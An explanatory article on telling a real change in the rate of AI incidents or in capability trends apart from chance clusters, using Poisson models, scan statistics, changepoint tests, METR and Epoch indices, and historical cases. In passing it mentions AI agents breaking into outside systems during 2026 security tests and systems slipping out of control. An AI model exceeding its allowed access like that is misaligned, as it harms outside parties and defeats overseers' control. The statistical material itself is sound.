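# Distinguishing regime change from noise after surprising AI incidents or capability jumps

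## Base rates, regimes and the measures of AI progress

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time or use. Insurers, doctors, aviation safety boards and people who study war use base rates, usually because they have nothing better. If a type of accident has happened about once a year for twenty years, the sensible starting guess for next year is one. People who study artificial intelligence have adopted this approach, counting incidents in which AI systems did damage or slipped out of control and charting how fast the abilities of new models grow.

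If three accidents happen in one month after two decades at one a year, the old rate may no longer apply, or the cluster may be bad luck. If the rate has changed, a forecaster who keeps quoting "one a year" will be badly wrong. If it hasn't, a forecaster who throws out twenty years of data will overestimate the risk, and may persuade somebody to spend heavily against a danger that has not grown. Forecasters usually have to choose before the next few years of data can settle the question.

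A regime is a period in which the process producing events or progress keeps the same parameters, such as the average rate of accidents. A regime change is a lasting change in those parameters, which makes earlier data misleading about the future. The changepoint is the date when it happens. Noise is the variation that an unchanged process produces. For example, a fair coin lands heads on all four tosses in one out of sixteen sets of four, on average.

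Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce an incident, such as hours of use of AI agents (models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions). Suppose agents run for one million hours in one year and three million in the next, while incidents rise from four to twelve. The yearly rate has tripled, but the rate per million hours is still four. Many disagreements about whether the rate has changed come from using different denominators. The right one depends on the decision. Someone staffing an emergency team needs the yearly rate, while someone asking whether agents have become more dangerous to use needs the rate per hour of use.

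### Four kinds of change

A regime change can affect different parameters:

- The rate of events: an incident that used to happen once a year now happens once a month.
- The size of events: incidents still come once a year, but the typical loss goes from thousands of dollars to millions.
- The level of a trend, which makes a step: one model lands ten points above the trend line, and its successors improve at the old pace from there.
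- The slope of a trend: an index that gained ten points a year gains twenty a year from some date on.

The rate and severity of incidents can change separately, so a steady count doesn't show how bad the next one will be. A one-time step and a lasting change in slope look identical on the day of the jump. Suppose an index gains 5 points with each half-yearly release, and then one release gains 12. The next two releases will add 10 points in total if the jump was a step, or 24 if 12 points per release is the new normal. The two forecasts for a year later differ by 14 points, and only later releases can show which is right.

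### Rival explanations for a cluster

A real change in the process is one of five explanations for a cluster, and each has its own consequence for the forecast.

| Explanation | How it produces a cluster | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Independent events at a constant average rate fall in clumps and gaps, not at even intervals | The old base rate |
| More exposure | More use gives the same fault more opportunities | The old rate per hour of use, multiplied by future use |
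| Better detection or reporting | Companies search their logs, or a new rule makes them disclose | A higher recorded count, with the true rate unchanged |
| A shared cause | One flaw produces several reports, which people count as separate events | A return to the old rate once somebody fixes the flaw |
| A real change in the process | Systems gain an ability or tendency that they lacked, or attackers find a method that keeps working | A new base rate |

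Several of these can hold at once, and one can lead to another. After a frightening incident, companies look harder, find older incidents, and disclose them within the same few weeks. Shared causes are easy to miss because the reports come from different organisations and look independent. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during security tests may have shared a cause.

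### Likelihood and the Bayes factor

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of another, or how many times more probable the data are under the first than under the second.

Someone picks a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six half the time. Four rolls give three sixes, then another number. A fair die produces that sequence with probability 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.0039. The loaded die produces it with probability 1/16, or 0.0625, so the Bayes factor is 16.2 in favour of the loaded die.

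The probability that the die is loaded also depends on how common loaded dice are. If it came from a box with one loaded die in every hundred, the odds before rolling were 1 to 99. The rolls multiply those odds by 16.2, giving 16.2 to 99, or a probability of about 14%. The factor of 16.2 itself depends on what "loaded" means. It would fall to about 3 if a loaded die showed a six only a quarter of the time, and rise to 27 if it showed a six three quarters of the time, a figure anybody could pick after seeing the rolls. Similarly, the claim that "something has changed" is too vague to have a likelihood until someone says how much.

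The same arithmetic limits what a cluster of incidents can establish. If tripled exposure and a tripled hazard predict the twelve incidents equally well, the Bayes factor between them is 1, and studying the count further won't favour either. To distinguish them, the forecaster needs data on hours of use.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version

Incidents can be counted, but measuring ability requires a scale. The obvious one is a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), though each benchmark is informative only for a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%, and that models improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. A curve that flattens near 100% is therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

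Their remedy comes from educational testing. Item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI applies it to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

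expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope. When C equals D the expected score is 50%. The slope governs how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

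A Bayesian fit estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a 90% interval around each model's score. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, so it does not smooth the index over time, which matters when looking for a changepoint. A model qualifies if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its zero is therefore arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, and calling GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be meaningless. Differences are meaningful because a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, about 8 for ARC-AGI and about 2 for WeirdML. But this follows from the formula, and no independent measure confirms that ten points represents the same amount of ability at 100 as at 140. According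 to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a trend's slope means nothing on its own, but a change in slope from an earlier period indicates faster or slower progress. The FAQ also lists limitations: developers can train towards particular benchmarks, an excellent specialist model may score low, and old scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits.

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore score models that the public has not seen, using tests that outsiders cannot rerun. Only a few models and tests link the internal and public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with public ECI values.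 It says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks.

The error bars reflect that worry. Anthropic refits the whole scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a score of 161.98 with a range from 158.20 to 169.00. This resampling can reveal that a score depends on a few tests, but it can't detect a bias that all the tests share. Hard tests are also scarce. Most of the benchmarks in the April fit were below the level of Mythos Preview, which widened the uncertainty at the end of the series, where forecasters most want precision.

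### The METR time horizon

METR, a Berkeley non-profit, measures AI models' ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR also measured the speed-up of research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs planned for each, while a program scores the results and reviewers look for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as follows, with simpler letters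 here:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on tasks that take a human time t, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). With invented values of a = 4.9 and b = 0.7, and time in minutes, that horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon is about 32 minutes.

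A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human would need for the task; the AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The right human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project.

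The values are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated in a research note on modelling assumptions that the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had to use an expert's figure for 29% of tasks because it lacked valid human timings. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, on the forum LessWrong, that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

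Long tasks are the scarcest. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, METR later marked estimates above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A jump between a value from an old suite and a value from a new one may be due entirely to the change of suite.

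### Straight lines on a logarithmic chart

METR's chart usually has a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between one hour and two is as tall as the gap between eight and sixteen. A straight line on this chart means the horizon is multiplied by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. If log₂(H) = c + kT, where H is the horizon and T is time in years, then H = 2^c × 2^(kT), which doubles every 1/k years.

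If a time horizon started at one hour and doubled every year, it would grow by one hour in the first year and eight in the fourth. The fourth year's gain would attract more attention, but both belong to the same regime because the doubling time is the same. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, a one-off multiplication of the horizon appears as a step up in the line, and a new doubling time changes the line's slope. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so the trend can be more reliable than any single point on it. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steadily doubling horizon appears as a straight line on an ordinary ECI chart.

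All this treats each doubling as the same amount of progress, which Nguyen and Fithian give good reason to doubt. They use the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs. The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model series that improved at a steady pace would move quickly through the flat stretch and then appear to slow down, and a forecaster who had only the chart could mistake that for a changepoint.

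## How often clusters appear by chance

The usual model of chance events is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If a period brings m events on average, the probability that it brings exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1.

If a hypothetical record of AI incidents averages six a year, or 0.5 a month, the formula gives a 60.7% chance of no incidents in a given month, 30.3% of one, 7.6% of two and 1.4% of three or more. Someone who named March in advance and then saw three incidents that month would have good reason to suspect a change.

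People rarely pick the month in advance, though. They notice whichever month has the most incidents, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one month in the whole period they have been watching has three or more. The probability that all 12 months of a year stay below three is 0.9856^12, or 0.84, so about 16% of years contain at least one month with three or more. Over 60 months the chance is 58%, even if the underlying incident rate never changes.

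### Windows that slide

Even these figures are too low, because counting by calendar month splits some clusters. Incidents on 25 March, 2 April and 10 April fall within 17 days, but a monthly count puts one in March and two in April. Anyone who would call those three a cluster is in effect searching every 30-day window. These windows overlap and share events, so their probabilities can't be multiplied together like those of separate months.

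Statisticians correct for this with the scan statistic, the largest number of events in any window of a fixed length. Terranova's *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* gives Joseph Naus's 1982 approximation, which starts from the exact probabilities of seeing no cluster in a stretch two windows long and in one three windows long. For the invented record and a one-month window, these are 0.952 and 0.921. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.967, roughly the chance that each further month passes without a cluster. The probability of a year without a cluster is therefore about 0.952 × 0.967^10, or 0.68.

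| Time watched | Three or more in a calendar month | Three or more in any one-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16% | 32% |
| 60 months | 58% | 86% |

### Many series, and choices made afterwards

Forecasters also watch more than one kind of event. Suppose ten independent series, such as data leaks, agent break-ins and fraud cases, each average 0.5 events a month. In a given month, there is a 13% chance that at least one series has three or more events. Over a year, that chance rises to 82% with calendar months and 98% with a sliding window. Someone who follows ten kinds of incident should expect a cluster in one of them nearly every year.

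This correction works only if the ten series and the window were fixed beforehand. Suppose three incidents happen on the 4th, 8th and 12th of a month. A commentator could report "three in a month", which has a probability of 1.4%, or "three in nine days", which has a probability of 0.05%. The second probability is almost thirty times smaller because the commentator narrowed the window to fit the events. The commentator could also narrow the category, to incidents at one company or incidents involving coding agents. Terranova points out that choosing the window after looking at the data makes a test more sensitive but leaves its p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme) unreliable. Nobody can say how many other windows and categories the commentator would have accepted, so there is no correct number to put in the formula.

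The cleanest remedy is to let the surprising events suggest a window and a category, and then to test these on later data only.

### Three air crashes and six cyclists

In July 2014 three airliners crashed within eight days. In Understanding Uncertainty's *Another tragic cluster* (2014), the statistician David Spiegelhalter calculated how surprising this was. Over the previous ten years, 91 commercial flights carrying at least 18 passengers had crashed, an average of 0.2 per eight-day window. The chance of three or more crashes in a particular window is about 1 in 1,000. But ten years contain 456 separate eight-day windows, and the chance that at least one of them has three or more crashes is 41%. Allowing the window to slide raised this chance to 59%.

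That last number is probably too low. A reader ran thousands of simulations that scattered 91 crashes at random over ten years, and 76% of them contained such a cluster. Naus's approximation with Spiegelhalter's inputs gives about 75%. The correction strengthens his conclusion that the cluster was unremarkable. The choice of ten years matters more than the correction, because the same approximation gives only 13% for a single year. Whether the cluster was remarkable therefore depends on how long one thinks people would have been watching.

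It also depends on the crashes being independent. Lumley (2014) noted in *Air flight crash risk* that two were accidents of different types and the third was a deliberate shooting. He contrasted them with the fires in the first Boeing Dreamliners, which were related. Three related fires would call for a search for the fault, no matter how often three fires happen by chance.

A cluster can still look unlikely after correcting for the number of periods in which it could have occurred. Six cyclists died on London's roads within two weeks in November 2013, when the average was 0.57 deaths a fortnight. Understanding Uncertainty's *When is a 'cluster' a real cluster?* puts the chance at 1 in 35,000 for a named fortnight and 1 in 168 for some fortnight in eight years. A scan statistic, which uses a sliding two-week window, raises it to 2.4%, or about 1 in 42. Even 2.4% overstates the evidence for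 a real change, because people chose to calculate it for London cyclists only after the deaths, and a run of deaths among motorcyclists or in Manchester would have prompted the same question.

### Flying bombs on London

The same formula applies to events scattered over a map. During the German flying-bomb attack of 1944, many Londoners believed that the bombs fell in clusters. *An application of the Poisson distribution* (Clarke, 1946) tested this belief on 144 square kilometres of south London, where 537 bombs had fallen. Clarke divided the area into 576 equal squares, which gave an average of 0.93 bombs per square. He then compared the number of squares with no hits, one hit and so on with the numbers the formula predicts for that average.

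| Bombs in the square | Squares counted | Squares expected (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 229 | 226.7 |
| One | 211 | 211.4 |
| Two | 93 | 98.5 |
| Three | 35 | 30.6 |
| Four | 7 | 7.1 |
| Five or more | 1 | 1.6 |

Clustering would have produced more squares with no bombs and more with several than chance predicts, and fewer in between. Clarke found no such pattern. His chi-squared statistic, which divides the squared gap between the two columns in each row by the expected number and adds up the results, was 1.17. Chance gives a value at least that large 88% of the time. Residents of the one square with seven hits would still have found it hard to believe that nobody was aiming at them. William Feller, who reprinted the table in his probability textbook, concluded that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster".

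Clarke had deliberately picked an area where the average density of hits was nearly constant, and his result doesn't extend beyond it. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated his test on digitised bomb maps and again found a close fit in a similar rectangle. When they sampled random circles across the whole County of London, the fit was worse, and the p-value ranged from very small to quite large depending on which circles they drew. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, found that over the wider region, 40% of the bombs fell on the central 16% of the area. The density of hits fell with distance from the presumed aiming point at Tower Bridge, and a relationship that strong had about a 1 in 10 billion probability of arising by chance.

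The bombs fell randomly within a neighbourhood, but some parts of the city were hit more than others. Incidents can follow the same pattern over time, appearing random within each year while the average rate differs between years.

### Events that are not independent

The variance-to-mean ratio is a quick check on whether counts fit a Poisson process. The variance is the average squared distance of the counts from their mean. In a Poisson process it equals the mean, so the ratio should be close to 1. For Clarke's squares, the ratio is 1.04.

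Suppose a record has 12 incidents in 24 months. If 14 months have none, eight have one and two have two, the variance-to-mean ratio of the monthly counts is 0.87. If all 12 fall in four months with three each, it is 2.6. With 24 months of data, chance alone typically moves the ratio about 0.3 above or below 1, so 0.87 is unremarkable, while 2.6 shows that the incidents are clustered.

The ratio can't show why incidents come in bunches. They would bunch if three companies reported the same flaw, or if some incidents set off others. The ratio is also poor at detecting a change in the rate. If the rate tripled from 0.25 incidents a month in the first year to 0.75 in the second, the expected ratio would be only about 1.13, well within the noise. The ratio ignores the order of the months, which is needed to identify a lasting change.

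Incidents that set off others follow a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, after the statistician Alan Hawkes. Seismologists use models of this kind for aftershocks. In a common version the rate at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all past events, at times tᵢ. Each event raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. On average one event directly triggers α/β others. If that number is below 1, each burst dies out and the long-run rate settles at μ / (1 − α/β).

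If three background incidents occur a year and each incident triggers an average of 0.5 more, the long-run rate is again six a year. If the triggered incidents follow within days, the chance of three or more incidents in a given month is about 6%, compared with 1.4% for independent incidents. About half of all years contain such a month, up from 16%. The parameters stay the same, so there is no regime change, but a forecaster who assumed independence would repeatedly infer one from these clusters.

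After a cluster, next month's expected count is still 0.5 if incidents are independent, but in a Hawkes process it stays above the long-run average for a while and then falls back. AI incidents could plausibly follow a Hawkes process when attackers copy a published method. Clustering alone doesn't establish this, so someone has to trace whether one incident led to the next.

### The technology outages of November 2026

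Between 11 and 17 November 2026, several large computer systems failed. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) list them for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down first. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration then grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Outages at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency followed.

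The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Their explanations differed. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Apple reported a faulty internal update. The FAA's first findings pointed to two sites, and a contractor had been installing a new router at one of them.

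Whether so many failures in a week is unusual depends on what one counts. Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, counted nine "significant" outages at "nationally important" institutions in the six days from 12 November, and found no more than two in any six-day period of the previous 90 days. But he chose the category and the window after the outages had happened, and the window runs exactly from the first outage to the last. He also relied on news reports to find the earlier outages. Trouble signing in to Marriott's website made national news in a week when people were looking for outages, but it might have gone unreported in August.

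Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, defines a large outage as one that draws more than 50,000 US reports about one company in a day. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that these happen a little more than once a week on average, and that the week it covered had four. At an average of 1.1 a week, a Poisson process produces four or more in 2.6% of weeks, which gives a 74% chance of at least one such week in a year. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, thought it looked like "a bit of a coincidence". The 30-day total was normal because October had been quiet.

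Two other weeks in the past year had even more large outages, one of them Christmas week. At a constant rate of 1.1 a week, a week with five or more should happen about once in three and a half years. Large outages therefore seem to bunch more than a Poisson process would predict, and did so before November, which makes the November cluster weaker evidence of something new. The November week did include the broadest disruption of the year, on the 17th, when Downdetector flagged 67 US services, against 16 on a typical day. Downdetector's data can't show what caused an outage, or register the failure of a classified network at the NSA.

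That failure provides the best evidence of an indirect link. In October, AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, including some at the NSA. Urgent patching is a shared cause that can make outages cluster even when none of them triggers another. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) reviewed nine outages from that week and found explicit reports of such patching only for the NSA. He also noted reports that Wall Street executives had told Congress of a wider connection.

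One confirmed case in nine doesn't explain the cluster, but it shows one way the base rate could rise, because AI tools are still finding flaws that organisations then hurry to fix. On 17 November itself, US authorities urged organisations to install another critical update, this time for Java, after a security company used AI to help find a bug. If hurried repairs are making large outages more common, Downdetector's counts should climb over the following months. Leaving aside the pandemic years, those counts had been falling from about 2022 until November.

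## Testing past data for a changepoint

Changepoint tests use the order of events, which doesn't affect the variance-to-mean ratio. They compare two statistical models of a record, one with constant parameters and one whose parameters change at some date, and test whether the second fits better by more than chance would explain. Economists and climate scientists have used them for decades, and other researchers have applied them to wars and AI benchmark scores.

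### Fitting a broken line

For a measure that grows steadily, the model with a changepoint is

y(t) = a + b × t + e(t), up to date τ

y(t) = a + b × t + s + d × (t − τ) + e(t), after date τ

Here a is the starting level, b is the slope and e(t) is the noise in period t. The changepoint is τ, s is the size of the step and d is the change in slope. The change is a pure step if d is zero, and a bend, where the line changes direction without a gap, if s is zero.

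Least squares chooses the line with the smallest squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line. It can't solve for τ directly, so the usual method, which Hansen (2012) describes in his lecture *Structural Breaks*, is to fit the rest of the model for each candidate date and record the squared error. The estimate of τ is the date with the lowest error.

Suppose an index has these values over 12 releases: 102, 104, 111, 115, 117, 126, 128, 134, 141, 144, 150, 158. The best-fitting straight line has a total squared error of 31.7. If the line can bend once, the best place is release 5, which cuts the error by 36% to 20.4. The slope rises at the bend from 4.2 points per release to 5.4, so progress appears to have sped up by 29%.

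These numbers are a straight line that rises 5 points a release, plus invented noise of up to 3 points either way, so nothing changed at release 5. One hint is that bends at different dates cut the error by similar amounts, 35% at release 7 and 34% at release 10. Hansen recommends plotting the error against the candidate date for this reason. A sharp minimum locates the changepoint precisely, while a flat one is consistent with a weak break or none.

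A broken line always fits at least as well as an unbroken one, because setting s and d to zero turns it into the unbroken line. The evidence for a changepoint is therefore how much better the broken line fits.

### Why the search makes ordinary tables wrong

A standard t-test works if someone names the date of the change before seeing the data. For a bend at release 5 in the invented series, it gives a p-value of about 5%. But release 5 was picked as the best of ten candidates, so using that p-value is like judging the busiest month of a year by the odds for a month named in advance. Allowing for the search over all ten raises the p-value to roughly 20%.

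Standard theory for comparing a model with a simpler version of itself is also hard to apply here, because it needs every parameter to be defined in both models. Piepho and Ogutu (2003) point out in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression* that a line with no break has no break date.

Searching the data for a break date can greatly inflate the rate of false alarms. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) simulated 1,000 histories of US output with no break in trend and searched each for the most convincing step and slope change. A test that should have raised a false alarm in 5% of histories did so in 98%. Part of the excess came from how the test behaves in persistent data, but after he corrected for that, the search alone still produced false alarms in about 70%. In the real data, the most convincing break was in early 1950. Its significance level was 0.5% if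 he treated the date as chosen in advance, and over 40% once he allowed for the search.

Economists had more often proposed a break in 1973, the year of the oil shock. Christiano doubted that they had chosen this date independently of the data, since they already knew that growth had slowed around then. Even searching only 1973–78 for a break raised the false alarm rate from 5% to about 20%. The same doubt applies to anyone who tests for a break at a famous model release after looking at the chart.

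The statistician Robert Davies devised one correction. As R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope* describes it, the procedure runs the ordinary test at several dates (ten by default), takes the smallest p-value and then raises it to allow for the search. In Davies's large-sample version for an increase in slope, the corrected p-value is at most

P(Z > M) + V × e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)

where Z is a standard normal variable, M is the largest test statistic and V is the total distance that the statistic travels up and down as the date moves through the series. A statistic that barely moves amounts to one test repeated, while one that moves a lot amounts to many separate chances to find something. With M = 2.5 and V = 3, the p-value goes from 0.6% to 3.3%. The result is an upper bound, so the test errs slightly towards finding nothing.

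Donald Andrews worked out how large the largest test statistic across candidate changepoints gets by chance, and published a corrected table of critical values in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). The critical value depends on how many parameters may change and how much of the series is searched. Analysts commonly leave out 15% at each end. Searching the middle 90% instead of the middle 70% raises the critical value for one parameter from 8.68 to 9.71.

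| Test | Ordinary 5% critical value | After searching over dates |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews, one parameter may change (chi-squared) | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| Andrews, two parameters may change (chi-squared) | 5.99 | 11.72 |
| Christiano, step and slope change in US output (F) | 3.1 | 10.2 |

Hansen notes that Andrews's table assumes the explanatory variables' behaviour stays constant over the sample. This is a problem for studying trends, because time doesn't meet that assumption. The table also works badly in small samples. In Hansen's example, a model of US output growth, the p-value was 0.008 using the table and 0.106 using a simulation.

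Simulation is therefore the safest option for a short trend. The analyst fits a line with no break, generates thousands of artificial series from it with the same kind of noise, and runs the full changepoint search on each one. The critical value is the test statistic that only 5% of these series exceed.

### The Bayesian information criterion

Many analysts skip significance tests and compare models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges each model for its parameters. With normally distributed noise,

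BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + p × ln(n)

where n is the number of data points and p the number of parameters. The model with the lower BIC wins.

A bend adds two parameters, the new slope and the date. With 12 data points, the penalty for adding them is 2 × ln(12), or 4.97. The bent line is justified only if 12 × ln(old squared error / new squared error) exceeds 4.97, which requires cutting the squared error by about 34%. Allowing a step as well as a bend adds a third parameter and raises the required cut to 46%.

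The invented series passed this threshold with a 36% cut. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, chance produces a cut of at least 34% about 6% of the time when the date is fixed beforehand, and in roughly a fifth to a quarter of series when the analyst may pick the best date. So if a forecaster fits a bend to 12 points and reports that it improves the BIC, an unbroken trend would produce the same result fairly often.

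Longer series are safer to search. With 54 points, the required cut falls to 14%, but searching pure noise produces a cut that large in only about 5% of series.

### Several changepoints

A long record may contain more than one change. Trying every pair of dates is feasible, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of changes. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives a dynamic programming algorithm that avoids trying them all. It first computes the error of fitting each possible stretch of the series on its own, so the number of fits grows with the square of the series' length. It then builds the best division into three stretches from the best divisions into two, and so on. Because the algorithm fits each stretch separately, the line can jump at every changepoint. The software company Estima warns that the method can't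 handle a trend whose slope changes while the line stays connected.

PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", minimises the total error plus a penalty for each changepoint, often the BIC penalty. It moves through the series from the start, storing the best solution up to each date and discarding any date that can no longer be the latest changepoint in the best solution. This makes it fast on long series, and it still finds the exact optimum.

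Fitting one bend to data that has two can miss both and place a bend where the slope doesn't change. In an example from *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022), the slope changes at times 400 and 600, but the best single bend falls at 500.

### Errors that look like changepoints

All the critical values above assume that the noise in one period is independent of the noise in the next. If the noise is positively correlated, a few high values in a row are less surprising than they look. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that when neighbouring errors have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of an average over a long stretch rises by a factor of (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 3, so 60 points carry about as much information about the average as 20 independent ones. Errors in AI measurements are probably correlated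 too, because successive models from one company share code, data and methods.

A step near the end of a series is easily mistaken for a slope change. Suppose an index gains 5 points at each of 12 releases, except the eleventh, where it gains 12. The best-fitting line with one bend has its bend at release 10 and rises 8.9 points a release after that. Its squared error is 81% lower than a straight line's, and the BIC would strongly favour it. But if the index kept gaining 5 points a release, the bent line's forecasts for the next three releases would be too high by about 5, 9 and 13 points. The remedy is to also fit a model with a step and no slope change. That model fits this noiseless example perfectly, but with realistic noise and only two releases from the jump onward, it may be impossible to tell which model is right.

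A smooth curve can also produce a false changepoint. If growth speeds up a little every year, a line with one bend will fit the data better than a straight line, and the estimated changepoint will fall wherever two straight segments best approximate the curve. Comparing the bent line only with a straight line can't distinguish this gradual acceleration from a sudden change.

Some changepoints are real shifts in the data but are caused by changes in measurement. *Single Changepoint Procedures* (2025) cites an estimate that American weather stations move or change gauges about six times a century, and that half of these events shift the average reading. A new task suite or reporting rule can also shift the average in AI data.

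### Power, and what "no change detected" means

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that for a shift in the average, power depends mainly on the number of data points multiplied by the square of the change, measured in units of the noise. Detecting a change half as large therefore takes about four times as much data. Recent changes, which forecasters care about most, are harder to detect than changes in the middle of the series.

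For counts, the corresponding test statistic is

LR = 2 × [k₁ ln(r₁) + k₂ ln(r₂) − k ln(r)]

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of events before and after the candidate date, r₁ and r₂ are the rates in those periods, and k and r describe the whole record. Suppose the invented record of six incidents a year runs for four years, and then the rate doubles. After a full year at the new rate, a typical record has 24 incidents in 48 months and then 12 in 12 months, for an LR of 3.5. That is below the ordinary critical value of 3.84 and far below Andrews's 8.68. The chance of detecting the doubling after that year is about one in six. Even three years at the doubled rate would typically give an LR of only 7.1.

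It would be correct to report that a test of this record found no evidence of a change, but readers would be misled if they took that to mean the rate hasn't changed. A useful report of a negative result includes the smallest change the test could have detected.

Low power also makes detected changes look larger than they are, since only those that noise exaggerates pass the threshold. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a shift of half the noise's standard deviation. With 100 data points, power was about 50% and the estimated shift was 62% too large on average. With 400 points, it was 7% too large. A forecaster who has barely detected an acceleration should expect the true one to be smaller than the estimate.

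### Has global warming sped up?

The debate about recent warming shows most of these problems in data that researchers understand far better than any AI series. After the record heat of 2023, several climate scientists argued that warming had accelerated. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on four records of yearly global surface temperature, three starting in 1850 and one in 1880.

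Beaulieu and colleagues fitted broken lines, with and without jumps, to temperature records. They allowed each year's error to depend on the previous year's and used PELT with the BIC penalty to choose the number of changepoints. In the models without jumps, every record had one changepoint, between 1967 and 1973, and none later. In the British HadCRUT record, the slope rose from 0.003°C to 0.018°C a year. When they deliberately ignored the correlation between years, the HadCRUT data produced extra changepoints around 2000 and 2012, one of which looked like the disputed surge.

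They then looked at 1970–2023 alone. The most likely date for a change in slope in HadCRUT was 2012, with an estimated slope of 0.019°C a year before and 0.029°C after, a 53% increase. This increase was not statistically significant at the 5% level, even without correcting for the search for a date. The test statistic was 1.53, while the critical value was 2.007 for a date known in advance and, in 100,000 simulated series, 3.108 for a date found by searching.

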